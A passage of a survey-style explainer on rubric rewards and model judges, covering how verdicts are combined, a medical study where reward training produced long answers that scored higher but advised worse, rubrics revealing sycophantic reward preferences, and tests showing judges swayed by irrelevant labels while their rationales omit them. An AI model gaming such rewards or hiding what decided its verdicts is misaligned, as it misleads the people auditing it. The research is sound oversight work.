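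The weights can be equal, set by experts, assigned by a language model, or derived from comparisons between responses (*Not All Criteria Matter*, 2026).

The best rule for training a policy depends partly on how the policy is tested. *AdvancedIF* (2025), a paper on following complicated instructions, compares three rewards. The policy trained with an all-or-nothing reward scored 58.1, the one rewarded for the fraction of criteria met scored 53.6, and the one trained on an even mixture of the two scored 55.7. Instruction-following benchmarks tend to require that a response meet every requirement, so the all-or-nothing reward was close to the test's own scoring. The paper also suggests that partial credit adds more noise from the judge's mistakes on single criteria.

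### How errors add up when every check must pass

An all-must-pass rule can reject many correct reports even when each check is rarely wrong. The ten checks in the earlier example, each wrong 5% of the time, pass only about 60% of correct reports (0.95<sup>10</sup>). Allowing one "no" would raise that to about 91%. In the security-report experiments by Asgari and colleagues, multiplying the checks' separate pass rates on correct reports predicted the share that passed overall to within two percentage points across 12 versions of their rubrics.

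They also changed the rule for combining the judge's answers while keeping the answers fixed. One model-written rubric passed 5.6% of correct reports when every check had to pass, and 69.4% when one "no" was allowed. Three rounds of rewording by a model had left the figure at 5.6%. Someone who audited only the criteria would have missed how much the rule contributed to the strictness.

That doesn't make leniency a good general policy. Under the team's hand-written rubric, some flawed reports failed only the check aimed at their flaw, so a rule that allowed one "no" would have passed them. To judge a rule for combining verdicts, an auditor needs to know how the checks overlap.

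### Sharing out a failure among the checks

When a response fails several checks at once, it isn't obvious how much each check contributed to the failure. Asgari and colleagues divide the failure among the checks using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. The method adds the checks one at a time and credits each with whatever changes when it is added. A check's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

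Let *F* be the set of checks that the judge answered "no", and |*F*| their number. A smaller rubric *S*, made up of some of the checks, fails the response if it includes at least one member of *F*:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \cap F \neq \varnothing \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Computing a Shapley value usually means working through every possible subset of players. For this rule there is a short formula for the share of check *j*:

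$$\phi_j = \begin{cases} 1/|F| & \text{if } j \in F \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proof adds the checks one at a time in random order. A check that the response passed never changes the outcome, so its share of the failure is zero. A failed check changes the outcome only if it comes before all the other failed checks, because the first failed check makes the response fail. Each of the |*F*| failed checks is equally likely to come first, so each gets a share of 1/|*F*|. The shares add up to 1, the whole failure.

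Suppose an ibuprofen response names the risk but fails the advice check because it never mentions a pharmacist or doctor, and fails the length check because it runs to 210 words. The three checks can be added in six orders. The advice check comes before the length check in three orders and after it in the other three, so each gets half and the risk check gets nothing. The weights of 3 and 2 don't affect this split, because under this rule either failure alone would have produced the same result.

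The shares become useful once a person has labelled some responses as correct or flawed. A check's share in failing a flawed response is its catch credit, and its share in failing a correct one is its false-fail blame. A check has a unique catch when it is the only one that failed a flawed response. Here is an invented set of labels from a pharmacist:

| Response | Pharmacist's label | Failed checks | Shares |
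|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flawed | risk | risk 1 (a unique catch) |
| 2 | flawed | risk, advice | ½ each |
| 3 | correct | length | length 1 (blame) |

The risk check has a catch credit of 1.5 and must stay, because without it response 1 would pass. The advice check has a credit of 0.5, but deleting it wouldn't change any verdict here. The length check has caught nothing and failed a good response, so it is the one to loosen or drop.

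The method showed where the model-written rubric for the security reports had gone wrong. That rubric's 92 checks were to blame for rejecting 34 of the 36 correct reports, while the hand-written rubric's 72 checks were to blame for rejecting one. The method also showed what models removed when they reviewed rubrics without labels. Of the 186 checks they deleted, 78 had caught something no other check caught, and only two were to blame for rejecting any correct reports.

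These figures depend on the labelled examples, so a check for a rare danger gets no credit if none of the examples contains that danger. Removing a check also changes the shares, so the auditor has to recompute them after each deletion. The method explains what the rule did with the judge's answers, but not why the judge gave them.

An overall rating doesn't show which criteria the response failed, so an auditor can't tell from it how much each one affected the result. The auditor could try to find out by rerunning the judge on every subset of the rubric, but a rubric of ten criteria has 1,024 subsets, and the judge might combine a short list of criteria differently from a long one.

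### When the printed weights mislead

Even with a formula, the printed weights may not show how much each criterion matters. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give each criterion a continuous score, computed from how much more likely the judge is to say "yes" than "no". Such a judge may be very sure about some criteria and hesitant about others. The effective weight of criterion *k* is its printed weight multiplied by the gap between the average scores of responses that meet it and those that don't:

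$$\text{effective weight of } k = w_k \times (m_k - u_k)$$

Here w<sub>k</sub> is the printed weight, m<sub>k</sub> is the judge's average score for responses that really meet the criterion, and u<sub>k</sub> is its average for the others. Suppose the ibuprofen judge scores length with high confidence, averaging +10 for short responses and −10 for long ones, but scores the interaction risk with low confidence, averaging +3 for responses that warn of it and −3 for those that don't. The effective weight of the length criterion is 2 × 20 = 40, and that of the risk criterion is 5 × 6 = 30. The policy would gain more reward from being brief than from warning the user, although the rubric gives the risk more weight.

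With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gap averaged about 22 and varied a good deal between criteria. Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gap, but this made the rankings worse. The share of groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores.

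Yes/no verdicts reduce the problem, though a criterion that the judge often gets wrong still has less influence than its weight implies. Yes/no verdicts also discard information. On the first dataset, Mistral-7B's yes/no verdicts put only 31.4% of groups in the right order, largely because they produced many ties, which this measure counts as errors. The larger Qwen3.6-27B put 62.8% of groups in the right order with yes/no verdicts and 84.9% with continuous scores.

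Fan and colleagues' solution is to cap extreme scores at limits recomputed for each group of responses. A policy trained this way scored 52.2 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 with uncapped scores and 43.3 before training. But the same score from the judge can count for different amounts in different groups, so an auditor needs the whole group's scores to explain one reward.

### Scoring higher, answering worse

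*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026), a study of medical advice, reports the worst documented failure of the weighted sum. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions, using the sum of the verdicts on each question's criteria as the reward. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for the particular conversation, the kind of score that training raises. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

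Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. The grades came from another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rather than from clinicians. But the pattern doesn't seem to depend on the grading rubric. When judges from two model families compared answers without any rubric, both preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

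The researchers found the incentive in the reward before any training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescoring them. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Under a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can earn as much as a correct decision about urgency and is far easier to produce. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) describes a related fault, in which a response earns points on one criterion despite failing another that the first depends on. For example, a response about ibuprofen that named the wrong interaction could still earn points for explaining it clearly.

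They then kept the wording of the criteria and changed how the judge combined them.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Changing the rule that combines the verdicts recovered about nine to eleven of the twenty-eight lost points. Shortening answers by 42% recovered about one point, and reweighting the criteria recovered none. So the rule explains some of the loss, but not most of it. The result also varies by subject. In science, the two alternative rules recovered little unless the researchers also rewrote the criteria. In writing, appropriateness improved under the ordinary weighted sum.

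The better rules give auditors less detail. In the grouped version, the judge returned one verdict per group, so an auditor can see which group failed but not which criterion in it. A developer could ask for separate verdicts and apply the same grouping by formula, which would keep the whole calculation readable. Putting all the criteria into a single group brings back ties. When the researchers did this with their own rewritten criteria, all the responses received the same reward in about two thirds of the groups of responses sampled in training.

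### Leaving the total to the judge

Gunjal and colleagues had already compared a formula (explicit aggregation) with an overall rating (implicit aggregation) in *Rubrics as Rewards*. In the first version of the paper, the best policy trained with a formula scored 0.298 on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, and the best one trained on overall ratings scored 0.319. A policy trained on ratings from a judge with no rubric scored 0.249, so the formula achieved more than two thirds of the improvement that overall ratings with a rubric did. *Rubrics as Rewards* describes fixed sums as more interpretable but brittle and hard to tune, and leaves the choice to the user. In its summary of the work, Scale AI favours trusting a capable judge over a simple formula for complex tasks.

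The overall rating trained the better policy, but its rewards are harder to trace. Why the rating did better is not clear. The judge may balance the criteria more sensibly than hand-set weights do, or it may benefit from seeing the whole rubric at once. In another of the team's tests, removing the importance labels from the rubric made little difference (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them), so the written priorities may have mattered little.

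A judge can also read the whole rubric but still return a verdict on each criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses both this method and separate judging. It treats separate judging as the main method because of halo effects, where a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. A halo effect would be impossible to detect from an overall rating.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what happens when judges combine the criteria themselves. The team asked 21 model judges which of two responses was better overall and, separately, which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. They then excluded two judges whose answers depended heavily on the order of the responses. When two of the remaining judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 judges split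 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent answers on insight found the first more insightful.

Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight each judge gave these qualities by fitting a formula to its choices. The weights were stable within a judge but differed between judges. In Gemma-3-27B's choices, empathy had more weight than correctness. Disagreement about the attributes also matters, since judges that picked different winners agreed only 66% of the time about which final answer was more correct. The fitted formula predicted about 82% of a judge's choices, so an auditor can use it as an approximate account of how the judge combines the attributes. However, it describes the judge's behaviour and not the computation inside the model.

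Listing criteria in a prompt didn't give the developers control over these weights. With one small judge, a six-criterion rubric improved agreement with the reference labels but moved the judge's fitted weights further from those that best predicted the labels. Fitting new weights to the judge's separate attribute verdicts worked better on average, raising agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. It also produces a formula people can read.

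### Rubrics extracted from a reward model

OpenAI's ARGO, short for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization, approaches legibility from the other direction. It starts with a trained scalar reward model and searches for a rubric that describes it. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, published it in March. Its objective is

$$\min_{R}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p,\ q_R\big)\right]$$

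*R* is the rubric, and the average is over many prompts, each with two responses. For each pair, *p* is the reward model's probability that the first response is better, and q<sub>R</sub> is the same probability from a judge using the rubric. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. A language model writes candidate rubrics, and a fixed judge applies each one to many pairs. Reinforcement learning then trains the rubric writer to produce more rubrics like those that best match the reward model. After each round, the system rewrites the rubric writer's prompt based on what worked.

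Sodhi and colleagues applied this to reward models trained on the preferences of two groups. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B were experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for A put relevance and concrete output, such as code or lists, ahead of accuracy, and described such output as highly valued even with minor inaccuracies. It also favoured accepting the user's premise and confirming it confidently, and penalised declining to guess. The team calls this mild sycophancy and warns that training could amplify it. The rubric for B favoured direct answers and short refusals, and penalised invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. The two groups had also seen different prompts and responses, so the contrast doesn't come only from their tastes.

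A third reward model, trained on people's comparisons of web pages, yielded a rubric that put content and visual design above working features. In one example, the model preferred the better-looking page despite its broken buttons.

These discoveries are useful, and nobody had to read thousands of preference labels to make them. But a rubric of this kind is an approximate description. For Population A, agreement reached about 76% on pairs kept out of training, so the judge and the reward model differed on roughly a quarter. Agreement also measures the rubric as a whole, so a single line could be wrong or redundant without lowering agreement much.

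The rubrics for Population B changed form during training. In the first 200 steps they used gates and caps. For instance, a made-up citation capped the overall score at 3, however good the rest of the response was. From step 200 to step 599 they used percentage weights, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. After that, most gates and weights disappeared and the judge did most of the combining. Accuracy rose sharply at both transitions. Sodhi and colleagues think the early gates were easy to misapply and that simpler scoring generalised better, though the criteria were changing at the same time. The rubrics that best matched the reward model therefore no longer stated how much each criterion counted.

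That omission matters for anyone who wants to correct the reward. Sodhi and colleagues say it remains unclear whether developers can edit a criterion to remove an unwanted preference and reliably get a better policy. They call for editing a rubric, training a policy against the edited version and checking for new faults. In *RubricOpt*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) partly tested this by continuing training from the same point with an old rubric and, separately, a slightly edited one. The edit had mixed effects. However, they showed the rubric to the policy as text while training it on fixed preference pairs, so no judge turned the rubric into a reward.

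The better evidence that edits affect the trained models as intended comes from Gaebler and colleagues' experiments with Anthropic's constitution, where changing a weight shifted the models in the expected direction. A formula combined the scores, so the developers could calculate how each change would affect every reward before training. With a late ARGO rubric, a developer who wants accuracy to count for more has no weight to raise and can only reword the rubric, run the judge again and see which scores change.

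## Whether the judge's written reasoning reflects what decided the verdict

The rationale is the only part of the record that offers a reason for the judge's answer on a particular response. The argument that it makes the reward auditable has three premises:

- The rationale gives reasons specific to this response.
- Those reasons are what decided the verdict.
- A reader can tell from the text which reasons mattered.

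If all three hold, a reader can check the reasons against the response and see whether the judge decided well. The first is usually true, since a judge asked for an explanation writes about the response in its prompt. The second is much more doubtful. Researchers have tested it by changing something that should not affect the verdict, checking whether the verdict changes, and looking for any mention of the change in the rationale.

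### Swapping labels between two answers

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge had to choose the better of two answers and give a brief reason. Half of the 200 pairs came from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and half were short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Below each pair, the prompt gave an invented label for each answer, such as a date of 2025 for the first and 1950 for the second. The team then swapped the labels and ran the judge again, which shouldn't have changed the verdict because the answers were the same.

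They define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels swap. Their tables give something slightly different, a net difference:

$$\text{shift} = P(\text{first chosen} \mid \text{first labelled new}) - P(\text{first chosen} \mid \text{first labelled old})$$

On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when that answer was labeled 2025 and in 42% when it was labeled 1950, a shift of 30 points. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in this figure, so at least 30% of the verdicts changed. The second measure, the cue acknowledgment rate, is the share of rationales that explicitly mention the label.

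Both judges favoured the newer label on both datasets, though Gemini's shift on the stories was only 4 points. They also favoured answers attributed to people over answers attributed to a language model, by as much as 22 points for Gemini on the stories. Their rationales cited clarity, fluency and completeness, and none mentioned a label.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. These are some of the results for the date labels. GPT-4o's figures are the same as in the earlier paper, so they don't count as a replication.

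| Judge | Dataset | Verdict shift (points) | Rationales mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | LitBench | 71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | ELI5 | 30 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | ELI5 | 37 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ELI5 | 37 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | LitBench | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | ELI5 | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | LitBench | 29 | 5% |

Swapping the dates changed Claude 3 Haiku's choice in at least 71 of the 100 pairs of stories, but none of its rationales mentioned a date. An auditor reading them would have had no reason to suspect that dates mattered. A date might be a fair reason to doubt a factual explanation, though it seems a poor reason to choose between two stories. In either case, a faithful rationale would have mentioned it.

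On ELI5, Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date, but they also often mentioned labels that made little difference, so a mention wasn't good evidence that the label had affected the verdict. Gemma referred to the author's ethnicity in 25% of its ELI5 rationales and Qwen in 46%, while swapping those labels produced shifts of 0 and −3 points. Some flips may have cancelled out, but there was no consistent preference. On the stories, both models mostly stopped mentioning labels, but the shifts remained. Qwen's largest shift in the study was 74 points in favour of authors labelled as educated, and only 13% of the rationales mentioned that label.

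### The reason came second

The main objection to both studies is that the judge had to give the number of the better response before giving a reason, so the reason couldn't have influenced the choice. Both papers relate their results to research on chain-of-thought reasoning, which normally means text that a model writes before its answer. But they tested explanations written after the choice, and found that these mostly don't mention a known influence on it.

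The judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, also date from 2024, and current models are far stronger. The judges had no rubric. The prompt asked them which response was better overall, "considering correctness and clarity", which left plenty of room for a label to influence their choice.

The results apply most directly to judges that give a score before explaining it, as in the single-rating prompt of Gunjal and colleagues. They apply less directly to judges that reason first, but these judges also read the label before writing anything. The label might lead such a judge to describe the newer story as fresher and more vivid, and then to choose it because of that description. The rationale would then have influenced the verdict but omitted the label's role in the preference. Or the label might determine the choice before the judge starts writing. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) also varies irrelevant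 cues about length and confidence, and compares judging protocols that might limit their effect.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a cue test in which the model reasons before giving its verdict. The experiment gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most readers had found the writer in the wrong. The model sided with the writer in 37% of cases without a cue, and in 95% when the prompt suggested that the writer was not in the wrong.

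Du and colleagues also measured, at each step of the model's reasoning, how likely the model was to reach its final answer. At least one step durably changed that likelihood by more than ten percentage points in 58% of responses without the cue, but in only 15% of responses with it. In one example the likelihood was close to 100% from the start, so none of the reasoning affected the answer, including any that mentioned the cue. This was a very small model on one dataset, but deciding who was in the wrong is a lot like judging, and reasoning first did not protect the model from the cue.

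### Answers settled before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model's answer could be predicted before it had written any reasoning. They used five small open models and four kinds of yes/no question. For each model they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and predicts the answer it will eventually give. They used the activations at the last token of the prompt, just after "Let's think step by step:". The table shows the results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B. The last column gives the probe's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

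| Question | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Is this behaviour socially acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

Where reasoning didn't improve accuracy, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began. It did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Its AUC on that task was between 0.69 and 0.78 for the smaller models, so those models seem to have worked out much of the answer as they wrote.

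Cox and colleagues then replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with mistaken reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, all five models changed more than half of their answers about anachronisms. Those models could answer just as well without reasoning, but they followed mistaken reasoning when given it. Altering a judge's rationale could likewise change its verdict, even if the original rationale had played no part in that verdict.

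They also pushed the models' activations towards the opposite answer while the models were writing. In one case, this led a model to state that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and to accept a sentence it had previously called implausible. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the answer contradicted it. They kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning. The method also had little success on the one reasoning model they tried, a model trained to work through problems at length before answering.

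Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar pattern in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mostly required recall, a probe could identify the final answer far earlier than a monitor reading the text. On hard questions that took several steps, the reasoning looked genuine. Backtracking and other changes of direction in the text occurred almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift, so they usually reflected a real change inside the model.

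None of these models was acting as a judge, but if the pattern carries over to judges, it should depend on the criterion. A judge can probably tell whether a response mentions a pharmacist before writing any reasoning. Checking a dose against a patient's weight takes some calculation, so the reasoning is more likely to produce the verdict. When a judge decides before writing its rationale, the rationale is no more certain to give the actual cause than one written after the verdict, though deciding early isn't a fault in itself.

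### Reading the judge's activations

*Opening LLM Judges*, by Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), applies probes to 50 open judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the better-looking of two answers is deliberately the worse one. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time. A probe trained to predict the human labels from the judges' activations reached 84.6%. Much of that could come from length alone, since picking the shorter answer scores 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for one trained on shuffled labels. Many judges' activations therefore contained information about which answer was better that their verdicts didn't reflect.

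The researchers also found some of the actual causes of the verdicts. They switched off a few of the attention heads (components that carry information between parts of the text) that contributed most to position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. This reduced the bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads.

That is direct evidence of what moved a verdict, independent of anything the judge wrote. It doesn't test any rationales, though, because Mukherjee and Sitaram took each verdict from the probabilities of the verdict tokens, without having the judge write out any reasoning first. They establish that a probe can find some information in the judge and that changing the judge's activations changes its verdict. They distinguish these findings from the claim that the judge used the information in reaching its verdict, which they don't establish.

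Reading the activations gave no advantage on two benchmarks where the judge scored a single response against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, because the judge has no second response to compare on length or position. The result is mildly encouraging for rubric-based rewards, but each benchmark had only 80 scored items, and a judge that sees one response at a time could still favour long ones.

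Activations can also help an auditor decide which verdicts to check. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three open models judge their own answers to mathematics problems and assumed a person could review one answer in twenty. Choosing those answers with a probe caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than choosing them by the judge's own confidence. The probes did worse on a different set of problems. Gulati and Wunder also can't tell whether a probe detects that an answer is correct or only that the judge takes it to be correct, because the two usually coincide.

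### Judges that change course while writing

Judges don't always give their verdict and reasoning in the order the prompt asks for. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) told five small open judges to compare two responses and answer with a single character. They recorded the first token and then let the judge keep writing. When the first token was a verdict, the judge's text ended with the opposite verdict in 0% to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the judge. For example, a judge might open with X and then conclude that "Response Y better follows the instruction". Software that reads only the first token would record X next to a rationale for Y.

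Such reversals were rare, but that doesn't show that the first token reflected a settled judgement. The judge might have written reasoning to support whatever letter it happened to write first.

On JudgeBench, a benchmark of technical questions, the Qwen3 judges didn't open with a verdict on 12–49% of pairs, depending on the prompt and the size of the model. Villuri and colleagues examined 924 such pairs. When they forced a verdict from the first token, by taking whichever verdict letter was more likely, the preferred response changed in 89.7% of pairs after the two responses swapped places. In nearly all of those, the forced verdict went to the response shown first. When the judge could write before deciding, the preferred response changed in 47.5% of pairs.

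In those pairs the writing clearly affected the verdict, which gives the second premise some support. But it didn't improve the verdicts much, and accuracy was close to chance either way.

When a capable judge reasons before giving its verdict, the verdict follows almost mechanically from the text. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied judges that classify the evidence for a claim as supporting, refuting, conflicting or insufficient. One of them, GPT-OSS 120B, had to write its reasoning before its verdict. In all 279 responses, the verdict word it wrote had a probability of at least 0.99998 given the preceding text. Xu concludes that the written reasoning determines the answer and the verdict only restates it. Bai and colleagues' model behaved similarly. Here too, the text may omit what led the judge to write it.

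Xu also tested two newer judges, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each judge first listed the evidence for and against a claim, then received that list along with the evidence and gave a verdict. The prompt told both judges, with examples, to report mixed evidence as conflicting. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, GPT-5.6 Terra still chose one side 27 times, and in 18 of those cases its own list contained evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 chose one side 33 times and had listed evidence for the other side in 23 of those cases.

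Some of these verdicts may have been reasonable, since a minor qualification doesn't always make the evidence conflicting. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, the evidence in the dataset refutes it for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear tight-fitting masks for long periods. Many people would accept "refuted" as the verdict. When two reviewers relabelled 20 claims for Xu, there was no claim that both called conflicting. The results show that a judge's verdict can fail to match the evidence it wrote down, but not how often the judge was wrong.

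An auditor who reads the record can see a mismatch like the one in Han and Kim's example, where the explanation was correct but the verdict was wrong. The effect of the date labels was much harder to see, because the rationales matched the verdicts and sounded sensible.

### Telling which steps mattered

Even if the rationale includes the real cause of a verdict, a reader has to find it. That is easy in three sentences about ibuprofen but harder in the hundreds of steps a reasoning model can write.

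Du and colleagues define the importance of a step as the change it makes to the probability of reaching the final answer:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Here *s* is the prompt and the reasoning so far, and *a* is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model ends at its original answer if it continues from *s*, and Q(s, a) is the same probability once it has also written *a*. The researchers estimated both by having the model continue 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counting how often it reached that answer.

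In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first step made no difference, while the second led the model to find a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%, even though the two steps look equally important. Few steps mattered. For Qwen3-1.7B with its extended reasoning switched off, under 2% of steps changed the probability by more than ten percentage points.

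They then tested whether language models could pick out those steps from the text. The best model without special training scored about one-ninth of the noise ceiling, the score that perfect knowledge would earn given the uncertainty in the estimates. Models trained for the task reached about half the ceiling when the final answer was wrong, but only 10–20% of it when the answer was right, perhaps because mistakes are easier to spot than good ideas.

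A step can score low on this measure and still be necessary. If a model is certain to carry out a calculation correctly, the probability of its answer is already high before the calculation and doesn't change afterwards, even though the answer depends on the calculation.

People did little better than chance on a related task. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people two models' reasoning on simple arithmetic problems and asked them which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one, meaning that the model would have written something different in its place if the earlier sentence had been missing. Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. In one problem about a runner doing 60-metre sprints, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by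 step", not on the one that gave the distance.

That example also shows a limit of the test. The distance was in the question too, so the model could still find it after the researchers deleted one mention. And the test measured what led to the next sentence, which may have little to do with what led to the final answer. Still, readers can't assume that the model relied on the sentence with the relevant fact.

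Both studies mostly used mathematics problems, and neither looked at judges. A judge that writes one short reason for each criterion gives the reader far less to sort through, though that reason may not be what decided the verdict.

### What a reader can still check

Even if the judge's written reasoning doesn't reflect what decided the verdict, it contains claims about the response that anyone with the response can check. A false claim is a reason to question the verdict.

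How much we learn from checking a judge's stated reasons depends on the criterion. A correct word count settles whether a response meets a word limit, but a judge could support either verdict on "is helpful" with true remarks. Rationales are therefore easiest to check when the rubric is specific, but a specific rubric already explains most of the verdict. Checking a rationale also doesn't show whether a person would give the same reasons.

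To find an influence that the rationale omits, such as a preference for a formal tone, an auditor has to vary the responses and run the judge again.

An auditor can use the judge's rationales to choose which features to vary. Qwen often mentioned the date and the author's ethnicity, so an auditor would have good reason to swap both labels, and would find that only swapping the dates shifted the verdicts much.

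## When the judge reaches the right verdict for different reasons than people give

A rationale can be faithful to the judge and still give a reason no expert would accept. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) describes a judge comparing two replies to someone whose presentation went terribly. The judge rightly picks the sympathetic reply over the clinical one, but explains that the sympathetic reply's bullet points make it easier to scan. If the bullet points did decide the verdict, this rationale is faithful, and an auditor can learn from it what is wrong with the judge.

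A judge can also give the same reason a person would, even when something else decided its verdict. In the label-swapping experiments, several judges favoured whichever reply carried the more recent date. If such a judge writes that the chosen reply acknowledges the user's feelings, it gives the same reason a counsellor would, although the date decided the verdict.

Comparing a judge's stated reasons with an expert's requires only the two texts, so it is much easier than finding out what caused a verdict. Several teams made this comparison in 2026. Their results help an auditor only if a judge that gives an expert's reasons also bases its verdicts on them.

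### Matching reasons one by one

The most detailed measure comes from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team. The paper uses 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts choose between two responses and explain their choice. The comparisons are spread evenly over general conversation, code, technical subjects and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split the experts' explanations into single, specific criticisms and dropped vague remarks and repetition, leaving an average of 4.4 criticisms per comparison.

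Each judge had to list its reasons in order of importance and then give its verdict. The team allowed every judge the same number of reasons, for example five. Another model scored how well each of them matched each human point, from 0 for no match to 1 for a full match. A vague remark like "better plot" earned little or nothing. Each of the judge's reasons could count towards only one human point, so a judge couldn't cover several points with one broad remark. The best total under that restriction is

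$$S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} s_{ij}$$

where s<sub>ij</sub> is the score for human point *i* and judge's reason *j*, and π is a way of pairing them off. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human points that the judge recovered:

$$RC = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{|H_k|}$$

Here *N* is the number of comparisons, and |H<sub>k</sub>| is the number of human points in comparison *k*. If the experts made four points and the judge matched two fully and one by half, its score for that comparison is 2.5/4, or 0.625. Bad reasons lower the score only if they take the place of good ones.

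Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best scored only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the experts' preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one comparison, a user wanted adverts for something called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a "count limit 100". The experts and both models preferred response B.

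| Experts' point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product, Tips | missed | matched |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit adverts | missed | missed |
| A's adverts run over 100 characters | missed | matched |
| B leaves out playing "in advance" | missed | matched |
| Share of points matched | 0% | 75% |

Instead, o3-mini praised B for its emoji, for labelling each option, and for a heading that described the adverts as under 100 characters. It didn't mention whether the adverts were within that limit.

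Wang, Liu and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean only that a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually means that a model behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. Nothing in the paper's results suggests that o3-mini was trying to deceive anyone.

The ranking of models seems fairly robust. Two different models gave nearly identical scores when used for the matching, and the ranking was similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons from a separate group of annotators. Individual points are more open to dispute. For example, the user never said whether the limit was 100 characters or 100 words, and all of A's adverts together come to fewer than 100 words.

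### Why judges can be right for bad reasons

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a second team at Alibaba, also used HelpSteer3 in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* to measure how often a correct verdict comes with a flawed explanation. The explanation was flawed for 44% of correct verdicts from a 7B RM-R1 model, trained specifically as a reasoning judge, 34% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one example, about the causes of the French Revolution, the judge picks the better answer for its structure and calls both answers factually correct, while the human critic had objected to historical errors in the other answer.

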